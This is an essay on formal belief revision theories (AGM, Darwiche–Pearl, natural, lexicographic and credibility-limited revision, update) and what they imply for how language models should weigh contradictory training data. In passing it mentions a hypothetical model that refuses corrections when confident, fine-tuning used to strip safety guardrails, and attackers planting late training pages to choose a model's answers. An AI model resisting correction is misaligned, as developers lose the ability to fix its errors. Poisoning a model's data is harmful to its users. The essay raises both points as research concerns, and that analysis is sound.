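To revise their beliefs to include "Okafor is chair", a reader first gives up "Okafor is not chair", which means also giving up "Lind is chair", and then adds the new belief.

Contraction usually involves a choice. Suppose K contains "Lind is chair" and "the chair signs the annual report", and therefore "Lind signs the annual report". A reader who has to give up the conclusion must give up at least one premise. The AGM method is to find the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, select the best of them, and keep only what the selected subsets have in common. Selecting the best requires ordering beliefs by how reluctant the reader is to lose them, which Gärdenfors called entrenchment. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory offers little guidance on where to get this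 ordering.

Revision has six basic postulates. Here Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X.

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result includes all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The person believes the new claim |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The person adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the person gives up nothing |
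| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | A coherent claim never leads to contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, then K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates extend inclusion and vacuity to conjunctions. According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), all the postulates are based on minimal change, the idea that new information should change old beliefs as little as possible.

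The AGM postulates enforce this only weakly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who, after learning something that contradicts their beliefs, gives up every belief except the new one and its consequences. This person still satisfies the postulates.

A belief set also doesn't record why the person believes anything. The same article gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then stops believing she had any children after finding out that the book is a novel. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, a further rule of AGM contraction, removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The reader would therefore believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for this was a novel.

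### Why the new claim might deserve priority

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, and its best defense depends on what counts as an input. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, explain that Gärdenfors takes a belief set to contain the claims a person accepts, and that revision by a claim begins only after the person has somehow come to accept it. On this reading, AGM theory covers how to adjust everything else once someone has concluded that Okafor is chair, but not whether to believe a newspaper in the first place.

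Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, makes the related point that revising by p adds p and its consequences, but does not add "someone told me that p". In the Bayesian treatment of the chair question, by contrast, the evidence was that a particular source had published the claim, and the reader could doubt the source.

There is a good argument for letting new information win when it is a conclusion that already accounts for the evidence behind the old belief. Suppose an editor reads all the articles that name Lind as chair, checks the company register, and concludes that Okafor is chair. The editor has already weighed those articles, so weighing the conclusion against a belief based on them would count them twice.

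Another argument is that developers need to be able to correct any error in a model, however deep. Hase and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if humans can modify its behavior even when the system has an incentive not to change, and a fully corrigible language model would accept any edit to its beliefs. This is desirable because a model that could refuse corrections whenever it was confident would be hardest to fix where it was confidently wrong.

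But correctability supports giving priority to the developer's corrections, which usually happen to come last. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune it after the developer has finished, and Hase and colleagues note that people have used fine-tuning to remove safety guardrails. If the latest training always won, an attacker's fine-tuning would override the developer's corrections.

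Research on lifelong editing, in which developers make a long series of edits to one model, has adopted the rule anyway. *WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) states it as "the later the edit, the higher the priority". The paper requires an edited model to give the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and to leave unrelated answers unchanged. These requirements are close to success and minimal change. The model must also retain earlier edits unless a later edit conflicts with them.

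### Why AGM theory leaves sequences open

AGM revision is usually pictured using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person ranks the worlds from most to least plausible, allowing ties, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When they learn p, they consider only the worlds where p is true, and believe whatever is true in all the most plausible of those. Every revision operator that satisfies all eight postulates works this way for some ranking.

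The ranking contains more information than the belief set. Two readers might both believe that Lind is chair and that the firm is in Oslo, but one is surer about Lind and the other about Oslo. If they learn that at least one of these claims is false, each will give up the claim they were less sure of. They started with the same beliefs and learned the same thing, so only their rankings can explain why their beliefs now differ.

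AGM theory specifies what the person believes after revising, but not how they should now rank the worlds they consider less plausible. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) identify this as the reason the theory can't handle iterated revision, in which someone revises several times in a row. When new information next contradicts the person's beliefs, they will have to fall back on those less plausible worlds, and the theory allows any order among them.

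The gap matters only when a new claim conflicts with what the person already believes. If each claim is consistent with the person's beliefs when they learn it, the AGM postulates imply that learning the claims one by one leads to the same beliefs as learning them all at once. The order therefore doesn't affect the final beliefs of someone who starts with no opinions and learns a set of compatible claims.

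### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997), Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed the best-known way to fill the gap. They argued that the AGM postulates are too weak and permit improper responses to sequences of observations, so they added four more. In their final version, revision applies to a person's whole epistemic state E, which includes the ranking. B(E) stands for the beliefs in that state, a for the earlier input and b for the later one.

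| Postulate | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | b implies a | B(E * a * b) = B(E * b) |
| DP2 | b contradicts a | B(E * a * b) = B(E * b) |
| DP3 | a ∈ B(E * b) | a ∈ B(E * a * b) |
| DP4 | ¬a ∉ B(E * b) | ¬a ∉ B(E * a * b) |

According to DP1, someone who learns that the firm is in Norway and then that it is in Oslo should have the same beliefs as someone who only learned that it is in Oslo. DP2 is the rule that the latest information wins. Someone who learns that Lind is chair and then that Lind is not should have the same beliefs as someone who only learned that Lind is not.

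DP3 and DP4 prevent having learned a claim from counting against it later. Suppose someone would conclude that Lind is chair if they learned that the firm is in Oslo. DP3 requires that they still believe Lind is chair if they first learn that Lind is chair and then learn that the firm is in Oslo. Under DP4, if learning that the firm is in Oslo wouldn't by itself make them reject the claim that Lind is chair, it shouldn't do so after they have learned that claim.

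Learning *a* should not change the ranking among the worlds where *a* is true, or the ranking among the worlds where *a* is false. The two groups can shift relative to each other, but a world where *a* is true must never fall relative to one where *a* is false.

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out that DP2 contradicts the AGM postulates if the new beliefs depend only on the current belief set and the input. The contradiction disappears once revision applies to epistemic states, because two people with the same beliefs can then respond differently to the same news. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) takes a more drastic approach, discarding the older of two conflicting observations and working out the person's state as if only the newer one had arrived.

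Together with the AGM postulates, DP2 implies that a person can take back a revision. Suppose a model believes that Lind is chair, then revises by "Lind is not chair", then by "Lind is chair". Under DP2, its final beliefs are the same as if it had received only the last input. It already believed that input at the start, so by vacuity it ends with its original beliefs. Hu and colleagues check for something similar by editing a fact and then using the same method to edit it back. They call any remaining difference in the weights toxicity, and find that it builds up over many edits. DP2 permits some difference in the weights, since it requires only that the model return to its original beliefs.

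### Natural and lexicographic revision

Many operators satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The two best known are opposite extremes, and both put the latest claim first.

Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, changes the plausibility ranking as little as possible while ensuring that the new claim is believed. It moves the most plausible worlds in which the claim is true to the front and leaves the other worlds in their existing order. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every world in which the claim is true ahead of every world in which it is false and keeps the old order within each group.

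Suppose a reader with no opinions learns p (Lind is chair), then q (the firm is in Oslo), then not-p. The numbers below rank the four possible worlds at each step, with 0 for the most plausible. The reader believes whatever is true in every world ranked 0.

| Step | Lind, Oslo | Lind, elsewhere | Not Lind, Oslo | Not Lind, elsewhere | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No opinions |
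| Learn p (either operator) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | p |
| Learn q (natural) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | p and q |
| Learn q (lexicographic) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | p and q |
| Learn not-p (natural) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | not-p |
| Learn not-p (lexicographic) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | not-p and q |

Under natural revision, the reader loses the belief about Oslo, although nothing they learned counts against it. When the reader learned q, the operator promoted only the world in which Lind is chair and the firm is in Oslo. It left the two worlds without Lind as chair tied, so when the reader learned that Lind was not chair, they had no reason to favor Oslo. If they had learned q before p, they would have kept the belief about Oslo, so whether they keep it depends on the order in which they learned two unrelated facts.

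As Friedman and Halpern explain, a reader using natural revision responds to any surprise by going back to the last point when the news would have fit their beliefs, and acting as though they had learned nothing since. On learning that Lind had left, a model that worked this way would lose whatever it had learned since Lind arrived. In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample, an animal appears to be a bird and, on closer inspection, to be red. When an expert then says that it is a mammal, natural revision drops the belief that it is red.

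Natural revision applies minimal change to the ranking instead of the beliefs. In this case, the smaller change to the ranking makes the reader lose a belief that lexicographic revision would have kept. Natural revision also treats recency inconsistently, because new information beats everything else when it arrives but soon becomes as easy to lose as anything older. The philosopher Hans Rott calls this problem temporal incoherence.

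Lexicographic revision is more consistent, since newer information keeps its priority over older information, but it can also be a bad policy. Hu and colleagues borrow an example in which a model has learned that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. One edit adds the claim that *Hamlet* was written in French, and a later edit adds the claim that Shakespeare wrote in German. They suggest that the later edit could lead the model to conclude that *Hamlet* was written in German.

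Strict priority for newer information gives a different answer. Suppose the model started with no opinions, learned that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, then received the two edits and took the second to apply to everything Shakespeare wrote. These three claims can't all be true. Lexicographic revision keeps the two edits and drops the oldest claim, so the model concludes that *Hamlet* is in French and that Shakespeare didn't write it.

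Booth and Meyer propose a compromise called restrained revision. It first uses the new claim only to break ties in the existing ranking, then moves the most plausible worlds where the claim is true to the front, as natural revision does. In the chair example, it keeps the belief about Oslo. In the *Hamlet* example, it keeps Shakespeare as the author and concludes that the play is in German. Booth and Meyer argue that Darwiche and Pearl's own reasoning rules out natural revision, and show that restrained revision is the most conservative operator that remains.

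This looks like an improvement, but the right answer still depends on facts that none of these operators use. If the claim about Shakespeare's authorship came from an unreliable website and the edits came from a careful scholar, giving up that claim would be reasonable. The rule that the latest information should win determines what to do with the latest claim, but not which older beliefs to give up. In a model with millions of beliefs, that question will arise after nearly every correction.

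### Whether to accept every observation

Friedman and Halpern dispute the success postulate, which Rott once described as "beyond controversy". They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy textbook and a lighter novel from the Tower of Pisa, and sees them land at the same time. The scientist probably won't abandon the old theory after one trial, and it isn't obvious that they should. Repeated trials might change their mind.

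More broadly, Friedman and Halpern complain that researchers propose postulates without describing the situation the postulates are for. In particular, researchers often don't say whether the person knows an observation to be true or only believes it. Friedman and Halpern consider both cases, and neither gives much support to a rule that the latest observation wins.

If observations are knowledge, they are true. In a world that doesn't change, someone can't observe that Lind is chair and later observe that Lind is not, because one of the observations would be false. DP2 therefore never applies. Friedman and Halpern show that, in this setting, making two observations one after the other leads to the same beliefs as making them together. Their order makes no difference, as in Bayesian updating on certain evidence.

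If observations can be wrong, a person should sometimes keep an earlier belief when a new observation conflicts with it. Friedman and Halpern describe a model in which the person combines how plausible each possible world was beforehand with how plausible the observation would be in that world. One surprising observation may not be enough to change the person's mind, so the model violates the success postulate, which requires new information always to be believed.

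Repetition also causes trouble. By vacuity, hearing a claim one already believes leaves the belief set unchanged, but it can affect which beliefs one gives up later. Suppose a reader believes that Lind is chair and, more firmly, that the firm is in Oslo. If they learn that at least one of these claims is false, they will give up the claim about Lind. If they had first received solid confirmation that Lind is chair, they might have given up the claim about Oslo instead.

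Rankings can record some of this, but the operators above record it badly. Confirming a belief has no effect under natural revision or under the operator that Darwiche and Pearl offered as an example of their approach. Under lexicographic revision, one confirmation can have a large effect, but further repetitions have none. A single report for Okafor would therefore change the reader's mind under any of the three, even after twenty independent reports for Lind. The toy rule from the introduction favors recent reports, but it would still give Lind a probability of about 0.79 at that point.

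Defenders of AGM theory can reply that all this concerns the step before revision, when a person decides whether a claim is good enough to accept. The scientist at Pisa has seen two books land together but hasn't accepted the general claim, so the scientist doesn't yet have to revise any beliefs to fit it. Logicians have developed versions of the theory in which a person can reject the input at this step.

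The reply preserves the success postulate, but most of the difficulty now lies in deciding which claims the filter should accept. That decision depends heavily on what one already believes, as the Pisa example shows. To justify the postulate for a language model, a filter would need to check claims against well-informed beliefs about Lind and Okafor. A program that scores web pages for general quality before training doesn't do this.

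The filter would also have to consider the articles together. Suppose a company's data pipeline approves an article naming Lind in March and one naming Okafor in June, without comparing them. The June approval then has no special authority. The editor who checked the register, by contrast, considered the articles about Lind before accepting Okafor. A later verdict on all the evidence should replace an earlier one, but that is no reason to favor a later piece of evidence. AGM theory is much more plausible as an account of verdicts than of individual pieces of evidence. But training still applies the same kind of gradient step to a verdict as to an unchecked article.

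The case for letting the latest information win is stronger when the world has changed. Logicians call this updating and distinguish it from revision, which is learning more about an unchanged situation. Suppose a reader knows that exactly one of Lind and Okafor has an office in Oslo. If they learn that it is Okafor, they should conclude that Lind doesn't have one. But if they learn that Okafor has since moved into an Oslo office, they shouldn't conclude anything about Lind, who may have been there all along. Friedman and Halpern note that treating observations as true is less problematic in updating, because "Lind is chair" can be true one year and false the next. But letting the last claim learned win gives the right answer about the present only if that claim is also about the most recent time.

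### Edits with consequences nobody can specify

Even if a developer is certain that a claim should win, it may be unclear what else the model should then believe. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of complete corrigibility, and give the example of an edit that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese. The model can satisfy the success postulate here, because the claim is logically consistent. But it is unclear whether the model should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, or how the history of the solar system would have to be different.

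The formal answer is to believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds where the moon is made of cheese. But this requires ranking such worlds by plausibility, and nobody has a sensible ranking. A developer could check that the model now says the moon is made of cheese, but would have no standard for judging its other answers.

Hase and colleagues have two reasons for taking the example seriously, even though no developer wants a model to believe this. First, developers may one day need to overturn a belief central to a model's picture of the world, and extreme edits can test whether their tools could do it. Second, a milder form of the difficulty arises with ordinary claims. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives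 at 10 Downing Street, it has little basis for choosing a new address.

The same is true of the edit that replaces Lind with Okafor. Lind may have retired, lost a vote or died, and each would change the right answers to many other questions. A developer could reduce the problem by training on a fuller account of what happened. This works for a real succession, because someone can look up the facts. It doesn't help much with the moon, because someone would have to invent the whole alternative history, with no way to tell whether it was the right one.

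Hase and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably decide that a revision process need not handle an edit such as 2 + 2 = 5. They also cite W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's picture of a web of beliefs, in which people can overturn any belief, but core beliefs are harder to overturn than those at the edge. The success postulate makes no such distinction, so one sentence is enough to overturn a belief about who chairs a company or a belief about the moon.

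## The view that well-established beliefs should resist later ones

On this view, one later claim shouldn't overturn a belief supported by plenty of independent evidence. Suppose five newspapers have each investigated who chairs a company, and each report favors Lind 4 to 1. A reader who started with even odds should now favor Lind by 4^5, or 1,024, to 1. If a sixth newspaper names Okafor, and its report favors Okafor 9 to 1, the odds on Lind fall to about 114 to 1, which is still a probability above 0.99. Unless something suggests the chair has changed, the reader should conclude the sixth newspaper made a mistake.

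Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) object in *In Praise of Stubbornness* that language models passively accept all their training data, even when it contradicts what they have already learned. This is also a security concern, because if the latest text always won, anyone who could get a page into the last batch of training data could choose the model's answer. If the model weighed evidence instead, that person would have to outweigh the existing sources, such as five newspapers.

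Someone who thinks order should make no difference can accept both arguments, because five independent reports deserve the same weight whenever they arrive. The two views disagree only if a belief gets extra protection for coming first or merely for being held.

### Entrenchment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five postulates that Gärdenfors proposed for entrenchment, which is how reluctant someone is to give up one belief compared with others. In the postulates, p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p.

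| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The comparisons are consistent with each other |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A claim is never more entrenched than its consequences |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for all q | Claims the person doesn't believe are at the bottom |
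| Maximality | If q ≤ p for all q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top |

When someone gives up p, they keep another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Suppose a student believes that gravity follows an inverse square law (g) and that a measurement from the school lab was accurate (m), then discovers that these can't both be true. The student has to give up "g and m", which, by dominance and conjunctiveness, is as entrenched as its less entrenched part, m. The student keeps g because "(g and m) or g" is equivalent to g, which is more entrenched than "g and m", but gives up the belief that the measurement was accurate because "(g and m) or m" is equivalent to m, which isn't.

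The postulates include nothing about when the student learned each belief. Gärdenfors thought people should hold on to beliefs with more explanatory power, so a law of nature should usually outlast a single observation. People don't always reason this way. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) gave people an if-then sentence, a factual sentence and the conclusion that followed from them, and then contradicted the conclusion. People gave up the if-then sentence more readily than the factual one.

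Explanatory power differs from evidence, though. A false theory that explains a lot could be more entrenched than a fact that explains little but has been checked by dozens of people. Entrenchment supports the argument about the five newspapers only if it depends at least partly on how good the evidence is.

Under AGM theory, even a well-entrenched law can't keep a contrary claim out, because of the success postulate.

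### Rules that can refuse a claim

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) covers theories that do not prioritize new information just because it is new. These theories drop the success postulate, so someone can hear a claim and still disbelieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions.

In semi-revision, a person adds the new claim to their explicit beliefs, then restores consistency by giving up whichever has less epistemic value, the claim or the beliefs that contradict it. The order in which the beliefs were acquired makes no difference, as long as the choice depends only on the combined set. For example, if a reader has one article naming Lind and one naming Okafor, the combined set is the same whichever came first.

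Makinson's screened revision completely protects any belief in a person's belief set K that also belongs to X, a set of potential core beliefs. The person accepts a new claim only if it is consistent with these protected beliefs (X ∩ K), and then revises their other beliefs to fit it. If X contains the inverse square law but nothing about company chairs, a person who believes the law will reject the inverse cube law and accept that Okafor is chair.

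Making a core belief completely immune to later training data is a blunt way to protect it, because a thousand careful experiments would have no more effect on it than one careless blog post. The philosopher Grace Helton notes that, on a widely held view, a mental state has to respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. If that is right, a claim that a developer had made immune might be more like a fixed rule than something the model believed.

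Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, developed in five different forms, is more flexible. It uses a set C of credible claims:

K ? p = K * p if p is in C, and K otherwise

So a person either revises in the usual way or changes nothing. Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, gave a version based on possible worlds, which *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) also sets out. Some worlds count as credible, and these always include every world that fits the person's current beliefs. The person then follows three steps:

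1. Check whether the new claim is true in any credible world.
2. If it isn't, leave all beliefs as they are.
3. If it is, take the most plausible credible worlds where the claim is true, and believe whatever is true in all of them.

Rejecting a claim outright can be too strong a response. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a rule with a middle option, for claims that are credible enough to raise doubts but not credible enough to believe. If K contains "Lind is chair" and p is "Okafor is chair", the possible results are:

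| Credibility of p | New belief set | Who the reader thinks is chair |
|---|---|---|
| High | K * p | Okafor |
| Lower | (K * p) ∩ K | No opinion |
| Not credible | K | Lind |

In the middle row, the reader keeps only the old beliefs that would have survived accepting p. This is the same as contracting by "Okafor is not chair", so the reader stops believing that Lind is chair and adopts no new belief in its place. That seems a sensible response when one respectable newspaper contradicts another.

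A reader can also accept only part of a claim, which logicians call selective revision. If an article says that Okafor became chair after the police arrested Lind, the reader might believe that Okafor became chair but not that Lind was arrested.

### Applying the rule to gravity and to the chair

The credibility rule works well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the ground is. Under an inverse square law, the Earth's pull would be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. Objects near the ground accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.0027. The Moon's distance and orbital period independently give the same figure. Under an inverse cube law, the pull would be 216,000 times weaker, and the prediction would be wrong by a factor of 60.

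To believe the inverse cube law, a reader would therefore have to reject the accepted distance to the Moon, the length of the month, the rate at which things fall, or the laws of motion that connect them. It is reasonable not to reject any of these because of a few articles.

The rule is much less helpful with Lind and Okafor. C is a set of sentences, so "Okafor is chair" is either credible or not, regardless of whether it comes from the company register or a careless blog. Nothing in the sentence makes Okafor a less likely chair than Lind. A designer could put the source into the input ("the register names Okafor"), but then the theory needs a further account of how far to trust each source.

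Another difficulty is that an incredible claim can become credible once there is an explanation for it. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) adapt an example in which someone hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. They ignore the claim, or put it on hold, until they learn that the king visited a local school that day.

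Standard credibility-limited revision has trouble with this example because it normally requires every consequence of a credible claim to be credible too. "The king visited the school and had lunch with my nephew" implies "the king had lunch with my nephew", so if the first is credible, the second must be too, even without the school visit to explain it. Booth and Varzinczak's operators drop this requirement, so a person can reject the claim about lunch on its own but accept it together with the explanation.

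A filter could therefore make training order matter more for a language model. It might let a claim through if the explanation came first, but discard the same claim if it came before the explanation, which would then be too late to help. To avoid this, a developer could put rejected claims on hold by keeping the documents and checking them again later.

### Whether holding a belief is a reason to keep it

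Epistemic conservatism is the stronger claim that merely holding a belief gives someone some reason to keep it, beyond their evidence. On this view, two readers with the same evidence about Lind could reasonably disagree because one of them already had an opinion.

The best-known defense is Gilbert Harman's argument in *Change in View* (1986) that a person may keep believing something unless they have a special reason to doubt it. Most people can't remember how they learned that Paris is in France, and if they had to give up every belief whose evidence they had forgotten, they would have few left. The argument fits language models quite well, since their weights don't record where they learned each belief.

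Papakonstantinou and Lagnado make a related argument about people in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*. Beliefs are connected, so changing one means adjusting many others, and they argue that resisting change is a rational compromise between staying coherent, being accurate and limiting computation.

The main objection is that conservatism lets a belief support itself. Suppose a reader has one report favoring Lind 4 to 1 and an equally good one favoring Okafor 4 to 1. The reader should have no opinion, but carelessly settles on Lind anyway. According to conservatism, the reader then has slightly more reason to favor Lind than a careful person with the same two reports. The reader learned nothing about the company from the careless step, so it's hard to see where the extra reason came from. A model whose answer favored Lind only because of how its training data happened to be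 shuffled would be in the same position.

I think the objection succeeds against conservatism as a claim about what is probably true. The argument from memory shows only that having a belief can be evidence that good evidence once existed. The strength of that evidence depends on how the belief was formed. If a model is very confident about Lind, its training data probably contained many documents naming Lind, but they could all have been copies of one press release. The argument from cost gives a reason to delay changing a belief, or to change it carefully, but not to think it is true.

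### What contradictory training does to other knowledge

Changing a language model's belief may also make the model lose unrelated knowledge. Clemente and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. They trained it on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new facts that didn't contradict the first set. Afterward, it still got about 93 percent of the original 2,000 right.

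In the other condition, they then trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the 1,000 new facts. The model's accuracy on the original 2,000 facts fell to 18 percent, even though those facts were unrelated to either set.

They also tried to protect the old facts by changing only neurons that earlier training had used little. With non-contradictory facts this worked, and accuracy on the old facts stayed above 98 percent. With contradictory facts it didn't. Here are some of the results for 1,000 contradictions:

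| Method | Old, unrelated facts kept | Contradictory facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning 8,000 little-used neurons | 22% | 28% |
| ROME, a mechanistic editing method | 15% | 16% |
| MEMIT, a mechanistic editing method for many facts at once | 61% | 20% |

MEMIT seems to preserve old knowledge best, but it also failed to teach most of the contradictory facts. Clemente and colleagues found the same general pattern in the larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although all these models are very small by current standards.

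The comparison between new and contradictory facts isn't entirely fair. The contradictions came in a third stage of training, and under ordinary fine-tuning the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn them. The extra passes probably don't explain all the damage, because it also appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, when the settings were the same for both kinds of fact.

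Ordinary fine-tuning on 10 contradictions left the model with 11 percent of the old facts, fewer than after training on 1,000. This is strange, because more contradictions should do more harm if contradiction is the whole problem. Training repeatedly on a handful of sentences might distort a small model whatever their content, and Clemente and colleagues ran the 10-fact test only with contradictions, so there is no comparison with new facts. When they restricted training to 8,000 neurons, however, 10 contradictions did much less damage than 1,000. The study gives decent evidence that contradictory updates are more harmful than new facts in these models, but the gap between 93 and 18 percent probably overstates the effect of contradiction alone.

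Even if the effect is large, it is a stronger reason for caution than for favoring old beliefs. A correct report that Okafor is chair contradicts what the model has already learned just as much as a hoax does, and training on it could do just as much damage.

Detecting the conflict beforehand may be fairly easy. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort statements into familiar, novel and contradictory, using the model's activations and the gradients that training on each statement would produce. The classifiers were about 95 percent accurate for the original pretrained model and over 99 percent for a model fine-tuned on the familiar facts. The task may have been easier than it sounds, since the novel facts featured invented people such as Sylvan Myrthil, whose mother tongue is Sylvan. Detecting disagreement with the model would be the first step of a credibility rule, but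 a classifier like this can't tell which side is right.

Despite the paper's title, Clemente and colleagues don't recommend that models simply refuse contradictory information. They point out that people who learned that Pluto no longer counts as a planet remembered both the old and new classifications, and why the change happened.

### Early beliefs and well-supported beliefs

The most serious problem for the resistance view is that a belief can be established because it came first. In the possible-worlds version of credibility-limited revision, every world that fits someone's current beliefs is credible. A reader with no opinion about the chair will therefore accept the first claim that is consistent with their beliefs, even if it's a hoax. The rule protects only against later claims, so an attacker can get around it by making a false claim early.

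Screened revision can make the mistake permanent. Suppose a developer decides that whatever law of gravity the model believes should be a core belief, so X contains both the inverse square law and the inverse cube law. If the model learns the inverse cube law first, that law becomes an actual core belief and blocks the correct one. If the model had learned the inverse square law first, it would have kept the correct law permanently.

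Resistance can also block a correction spread across several reports. Suppose a reader ignores any report weaker than their current odds against it. Two independent reports favor Lind 4 to 1 each, and three favor Okafor 3 to 1 each. Together, all five favor Okafor 27 to 16, a probability of about 0.63.

| Reports read first | What the reader ignores | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| The two for Lind | All three for Okafor | 16 to 1 on Lind |
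| The three for Okafor | Both for Lind | 27 to 1 on Okafor |

The reader becomes confident of opposite things in the two cases, much like Kelly's dogmatist. In the first case, a hundred more reports for Okafor would make no difference, because the reader rejects each one separately and keeps no trace of it.

The best reply is that a belief's resistance should depend on how much support it has, not on when it arrived. If two reports conflict, the first should get no more protection than the second would have had if it had come first. And a report that is too weak to change someone's mind should still make the claim it supports more plausible to them. Logicians have proposed operations that do this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls improvement. Later evidence can then lead the person to believe the claim.

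The reply also allows deliberate corrections, since a verdict that already accounts for the old evidence doesn't have to outweigh it. But a model can make this exception only if it can tell a verdict from just another article, and an attacker would present a hoax as a verdict.

This version of the view seems right to me, but it no longer gives order an independent role. On a question whose answer doesn't change, such as what the law of gravity is, a model whose beliefs resist revision exactly as much as their evidence warrants will reach the same belief whichever evidence came first.

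When the answer to a question changes over time, even strong support for an earlier answer may give little reason to resist a later one. Five careful reports from 2019 that Lind is chair should make a reader very reluctant to believe that Okafor was chair that year, but much less reluctant to believe that Okafor is chair now. By contrast, the law of gravity does not change, so every good measurement of it ever made still counts against an inverse cube law.

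## The view that order matters only as evidence about time and source

On this view, the order of reports matters only as evidence about when they were written and how reliable they are. A later report may describe a later state of the world, or its author may have had more time to check. A reader who already knows when each author was writing and how far to trust them learns nothing more from the order.

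Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, describe someone who comes home to three answering-machine messages from friends, each independently reporting on a party the person missed. The order of the messages does not matter. They add that older reports of an ancient event may deserve more weight than recent ones, other things being equal, because their authors were closer to it.

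If every article has a date and a known source, this view agrees with the view that order should make no difference. The two views differ when dates or sources are missing and training order might be a clue to them.

### Revising beliefs and updating them

Dates matter because two conflicting reports can both be true if the world changed between them. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguish revision from update, in which beliefs change because the world has changed. Instructing a database to increase Joe's salary by 5 percent is an update. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that no single set of postulates suits both revision and update, and that the AGM postulates need drastic modification before they describe update.

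Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, describes their main example, which works like the earlier one about offices in Oslo. Someone looks into a badly lit room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and can't tell which. They then tell a robot to make sure the book is on the floor.

| Possibility beforehand | After revising by "the book is not on the table" | After updating by the same claim |
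|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Ruled out | Nothing is on the table |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Only the magazine is on the table | Only the magazine is on the table |

Revision keeps only the possibility that already fits the new claim, so the person wrongly concludes that the magazine is on the table. Update changes each possibility separately and keeps all the results, so the person still has no opinion about the magazine.

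In the running example, a reader who revises their beliefs after reading "Okafor is chair" concludes that the articles about Lind were wrong. A reader who updates their beliefs concludes that Lind used to be chair and Okafor has since taken over.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, find the contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading. Revision requires only sentences whose truth doesn't change, such as "Lind was chair in 2019", so it can be used even when the world changes. They show that update becomes very close to AGM revision if every sentence includes a time. The one remaining difference is that AGM revision needs a complete plausibility ranking, while update allows some possibilities to be incomparable.

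They also show that update rests on a strong assumption, that unusual events happen as late as possible. Under update, someone who believed in 2019 that Lind was chair, and heard nothing more until learning in 2024 that Okafor is, would conclude that the change has only just happened, and never that they had been wrong about 2019. So update assumes one row of the table in the introduction (Okafor succeeded Lind), and undated revision assumes another.

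Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* shows that update can fail even when the world has changed. On Monday, Alice is head of the computer science lab and Bob is head of the math lab. On Tuesday, someone learns that one of them has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday, they learn that Charles is now head of the math lab. They should conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice is still in her post.

Update can't reach this conclusion. After Tuesday there are two possibilities, one in which Alice resigned and one in which Bob did. Wednesday's news should rule out the first, because heads of labs tend to keep their jobs. But update keeps both possibilities and puts Charles in charge of the math lab in each, so whether Alice resigned remains unsettled. Revision with dated sentences can use Wednesday's news to infer what happened on Tuesday, because it starts from Monday's facts and the assumption that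 people usually stay in their posts.

Lang explains that update describes the effect of an action whose results nobody observes, such as the instruction to the robot. An article about a company is an observation, and it can be evidence about the past as well as the present. Dated revision therefore seems a better standard than update for what a language model should learn from its training text.

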